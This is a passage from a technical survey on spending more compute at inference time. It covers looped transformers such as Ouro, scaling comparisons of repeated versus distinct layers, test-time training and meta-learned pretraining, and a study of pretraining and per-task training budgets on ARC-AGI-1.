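Here p_t is the probability of stopping after repetition t, and ℓ_t is the prediction loss at that point. H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is largest when all four are equal. Without this term, the deepest repetition's slightly better results would give it more of the training signal, which would improve its results further, until the gate never stopped early. In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained the gate to continue only when another repetition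 lowered the loss by more than about 0.005.

They had started with eight repetitions, but the loss kept spiking, so after 3 trillion tokens they cut the number to four. The finished models have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The table compares them, at four repetitions, with larger ordinary models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
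|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH-500 | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |

The Ouro models match networks about three times their size, but they don't use less compute per token than those networks. Four repetitions of the 1.4-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as one pass through an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters. I estimate, by multiplying size by tokens, that training it took about 40% of the compute used to train Qwen3-4B, but the two families were trained on different text. Ouro's last training stages included many worked solutions, which may explain part of its large lead on MATH-500.

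Zhu and colleagues estimated that looped and ordinary networks both store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but found looped ones much better at combining facts. A likely reason is that an ordinary network may work out the intermediate name in a two-step question only after the layers that could recall the second fact have run. A looped network runs those layers again, so it could still recall that fact.

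RL has not yet worked well on looped models. Zhu and colleagues tried it on the Ouro models after fine-tuning them on 8.3 million examples, many with long written reasoning, and got no significant improvement. Software for generating attempts quickly requires every token to take the same path through the network, which conflicts with letting some tokens stop after fewer repetitions. RL with exactly four repetitions ran normally but didn't help either, perhaps because such small models had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning.

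### Repeated or distinct layers at equal compute

Running four layers eight times takes as much compute as running 32 different layers once. To find out which is better, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models in which every token passed through 20 layers. In some models all 20 were distinct, and in others a shared block ran two, four or eight times. Models of the same width therefore used almost the same compute per token, both in training and at use, but the looped ones had fewer parameters. The results fit a modified Chinchilla formula:

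$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_rec counts those in the repeated block, and r is the number of repetitions. φ would be 1 if repeating a block were as good as adding new ones, and 0 if repetition added nothing. Schwethelm and colleagues measured 0.46, so running a block four times was worth about 1.9 distinct blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four repetitions did about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much training compute as a model with one billion parameters.

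At the best size for each training budget, models with four repetitions had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary ones. The gap was still 0.06 in a test with about 20 times more compute than the largest of the main runs. A better way of passing information between repetitions raised φ to 0.65, while limiting the backward pass to the later repetitions, as Geiping and colleagues did, lowered it to 0.38. The disadvantage of sharing layers therefore depends partly on the design and may shrink.

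Other comparisons mostly agree. *CHASE* (2026) found that ordinary models predicted text best at equal FLOP, although looped models had competitive average scores on other tests. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) compared four designs and found that plain looped models improved least with added compute. Adding a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the stored parameters, moved looped models ahead of ordinary ones, but a mixture of experts without looping did best.

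Prairie and colleagues got a more favourable result because they also held the number of parameters fixed. A developer with more training compute can then add text or repetitions, but not layers. With 140 million parameters and 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model with eight repetitions scored 14.6 on a collection of language tests, compared with 13.0 for a model trained on more text without looping. At a sixteenth of that compute, looping gave no advantage. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) similarly concludes that the best design depends on what is scarce, with distinct layers generally better when training compute is limited and repeated layers attractive when memory is limited.

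Repeated layers can also help when text is scarce. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model with 97 million parameters scored 76.2% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, while an ordinary 48-layer model with about 350 million parameters and the same inference compute scored 70.8%. The deeper ordinary models had a lower loss on their training text but did worse on the test, which suggests they overfitted.

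These comparisons mostly fix the number of repetitions, so they don't measure how much computation looped models could save by stopping early on easy tokens. They also don't settle whether looping especially helps reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematics problems, but their models may have been too small to show one.

### Updating the weights on the task at hand

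A looped model's state changes as it computes, but its weights stay the same. Test-time training changes the model's weights during use. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The program makes training examples out of the test input.
2. The model takes gradient steps on those examples.
3. The model answers with its updated weights.
4. The program restores the original weights, or keeps the new ones for later inputs.

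The examples need no human labels. An image model can rotate a picture and learn to tell which way up it is, and a language model can learn to predict the tokens of its own prompt. Niu and colleagues warn that this training helps only if it is related to the real task. Training on the model's own confident predictions is riskier, because it can reinforce mistakes.

Gradient steps take a lot of compute. If a language model with N parameters trains ten times on a 10,000-token prompt, it uses about 600,000N FLOP, enough to write 300,000 tokens of reasoning. Updating only a small set of added weights reduces memory use and makes it easier to serve many users from one shared model, but the model still has to process the examples.

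### Pretraining for performance after the update

Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that work well as they are. A developer who expects the model to update itself can instead look for weights that work well after the update:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \text{average over tasks of } L_{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{practice}}(\theta)\big)$$

The expression in brackets gives the weights after one gradient step of size η on a task's practice examples, and L_test is the loss on that task's test questions. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Niu and colleagues list MT3 as a method that meta-learns its objective for test-time training.

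A model with a single weight θ shows how the two objectives can have different minima. Suppose two tasks are equally common and have losses of θ²/2 and 2(θ − 10)², and the model takes one gradient step of size 0.2 on whichever task it gets.

| Starting weight | Average loss before the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (best without an update) | 20 | 10.4 |
| 2 (best with an update) | 65 | 3.2 |

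The second task has a steep loss, so one step corrects most of the error there. A step helps less on the first task, so the best starting weight is close to that task's optimum. Someone who tested the two models without updates would choose the one that does worse after the update.

For a language model, the start of a long document could serve as the practice examples and the rest as the test. Pretraining would then favour starting weights that can be updated quickly to suit the text the model has just processed. This changes the objective, so it is qualitatively new pretraining by the definition used here. It also takes a lot of compute, because every training step has to carry out the updates and then calculate how the starting weights affected their result.

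### Two training budgets on ARC

Even ordinary pretraining can affect how much a model gains from later weight updates. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) measured this on ARC-AGI-1. Each task gives a few pairs of coloured grids that demonstrate a hidden rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new grid. The demonstrations include correct answers, so the model can train on those rather than on its own guesses.

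Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck used two small networks: VARC, which has 18 million parameters and treats the grids as images, and TRM, which has 7 million and is itself a looped model. For each network, they tried every combination of five pretraining budgets, one of them zero, and four budgets for training on each test task. A budget specified how many times they showed the network a demonstration pair and how many variants of each task they trained it on. They made the variants by rotating, reflecting or recolouring the grids. After each test task, they reset the network to its pretrained weights.

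The table gives the share of 400 test tasks solved when the network could submit two answers. The smaller per-task budget was about 15,000 pairs and the larger about 300,000. All pretraining in the table used 51 variants.

| Network | Pairs seen in pretraining | 51 variants, small budget | 51 variants, large budget | 1,001 variants, small budget | 1,001 variants, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
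| VARC | None | 26.1% | 34.4% | 16.1% | 35.5% |
| VARC | 40 million | 34.9% | 39.4% | 32.4% | 39.3% |
| VARC | 130 million | 34.3% | 40.0% | 33.1% | 36.8% |
| TRM | None | 2.4% | 10.4% | 1.9% | 19.6% |
| TRM | 40 million | 28.0% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| TRM | 130 million | 29.0% | 33.4% | 31.4% | 37.5% |

Per-task training could largely replace pretraining for VARC. It solved 34.9% of the tasks with 40 million pairs of pretraining and a small amount of training on each task, and 34.4% with no pretraining and 20 times as much training on each task. Pretraining took 86.5 A100-hours in total across eight chips, while the extra per-task training added about 27 minutes per task. Pretraining therefore used less compute in total once there were more than about 194 tasks.

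TRM depended much more on pretraining. Its best score without pretraining was 19.6%, after 153 chip-hours of training on the 400 tasks. With 42 chip-hours of pretraining and 10 of per-task training, it reached 28.0%. More training on each task might have closed the gap, so this isn't evidence that 19.6% is the limit without pretraining.

Pretraining usually reduced the benefit of the larger per-task budget, but more per-task training still helped in all 20 comparisons across both networks. With 51 variants, the larger budget added 8.3 points to VARC's score without pretraining and 4.5 points after pretraining on 40 million pairs. Both networks got their best scores by combining pretraining with the larger per-task budget, which took 191 chip-hours for VARC and 153 for TRM over the 400 tasks.

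More pretraining, by contrast, helped less consistently. Going from 40 million to 130 million pairs improved TRM's score in all eight comparisons but VARC's in only four. Each result comes from one run, and with 400 tasks the standard error of a score is about 2.4 points, so small differences are weak evidence. The networks are also tiny and learned only from ARC's own tasks. Claude Opus 5 scores far higher on ARC-AGI-1, so the study is more useful for understanding how the two budgets interact than for finding the best way to solve ARC.

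### When the work happens and how many tasks it serves

TRM's original training procedure included the demonstrations from the test tasks alongside those from the training tasks. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck instead train on each test task's demonstrations when the task arrives. The network takes gradient steps on the same demonstrations either way, but these steps count as training compute in the original procedure and as inference compute in the new one. Training and inference compute therefore can't be distinguished by the operation performed.

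Pretraining still differs from per-task computation in how many tasks share the work. Spread over 400 tasks, VARC's 86.5 hours of pretraining come to 13 minutes per task. Spread over 40,000, they come to 8 seconds. The smaller per-task budget stays at 112 seconds however many tasks there are. This difference is a matter of degree, since computation after release can also be shared. A company could update a model once on its own documents and then ask it thousands of questions.

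The timing of weight updates also matters. At test time, VARC can practise the one rule that the demonstrations show, whereas pretraining has to prepare it for every rule that might come up. Jones gave the same reason for why search could replace so much training in Hex. The advantage of updating at test time disappears if the developer knows the tasks in advance, as with TRM's original procedure.

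The limits on depth still hold too, but they apply to a single pass with weights fixed in advance. Each gradient step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so gradient steps can add depth, as written tokens and repeated layers do. If solving a problem requires a long sequence of steps that depend on its details, a model of limited depth has to carry out those steps after it receives the problem, whether or not they change its weights.
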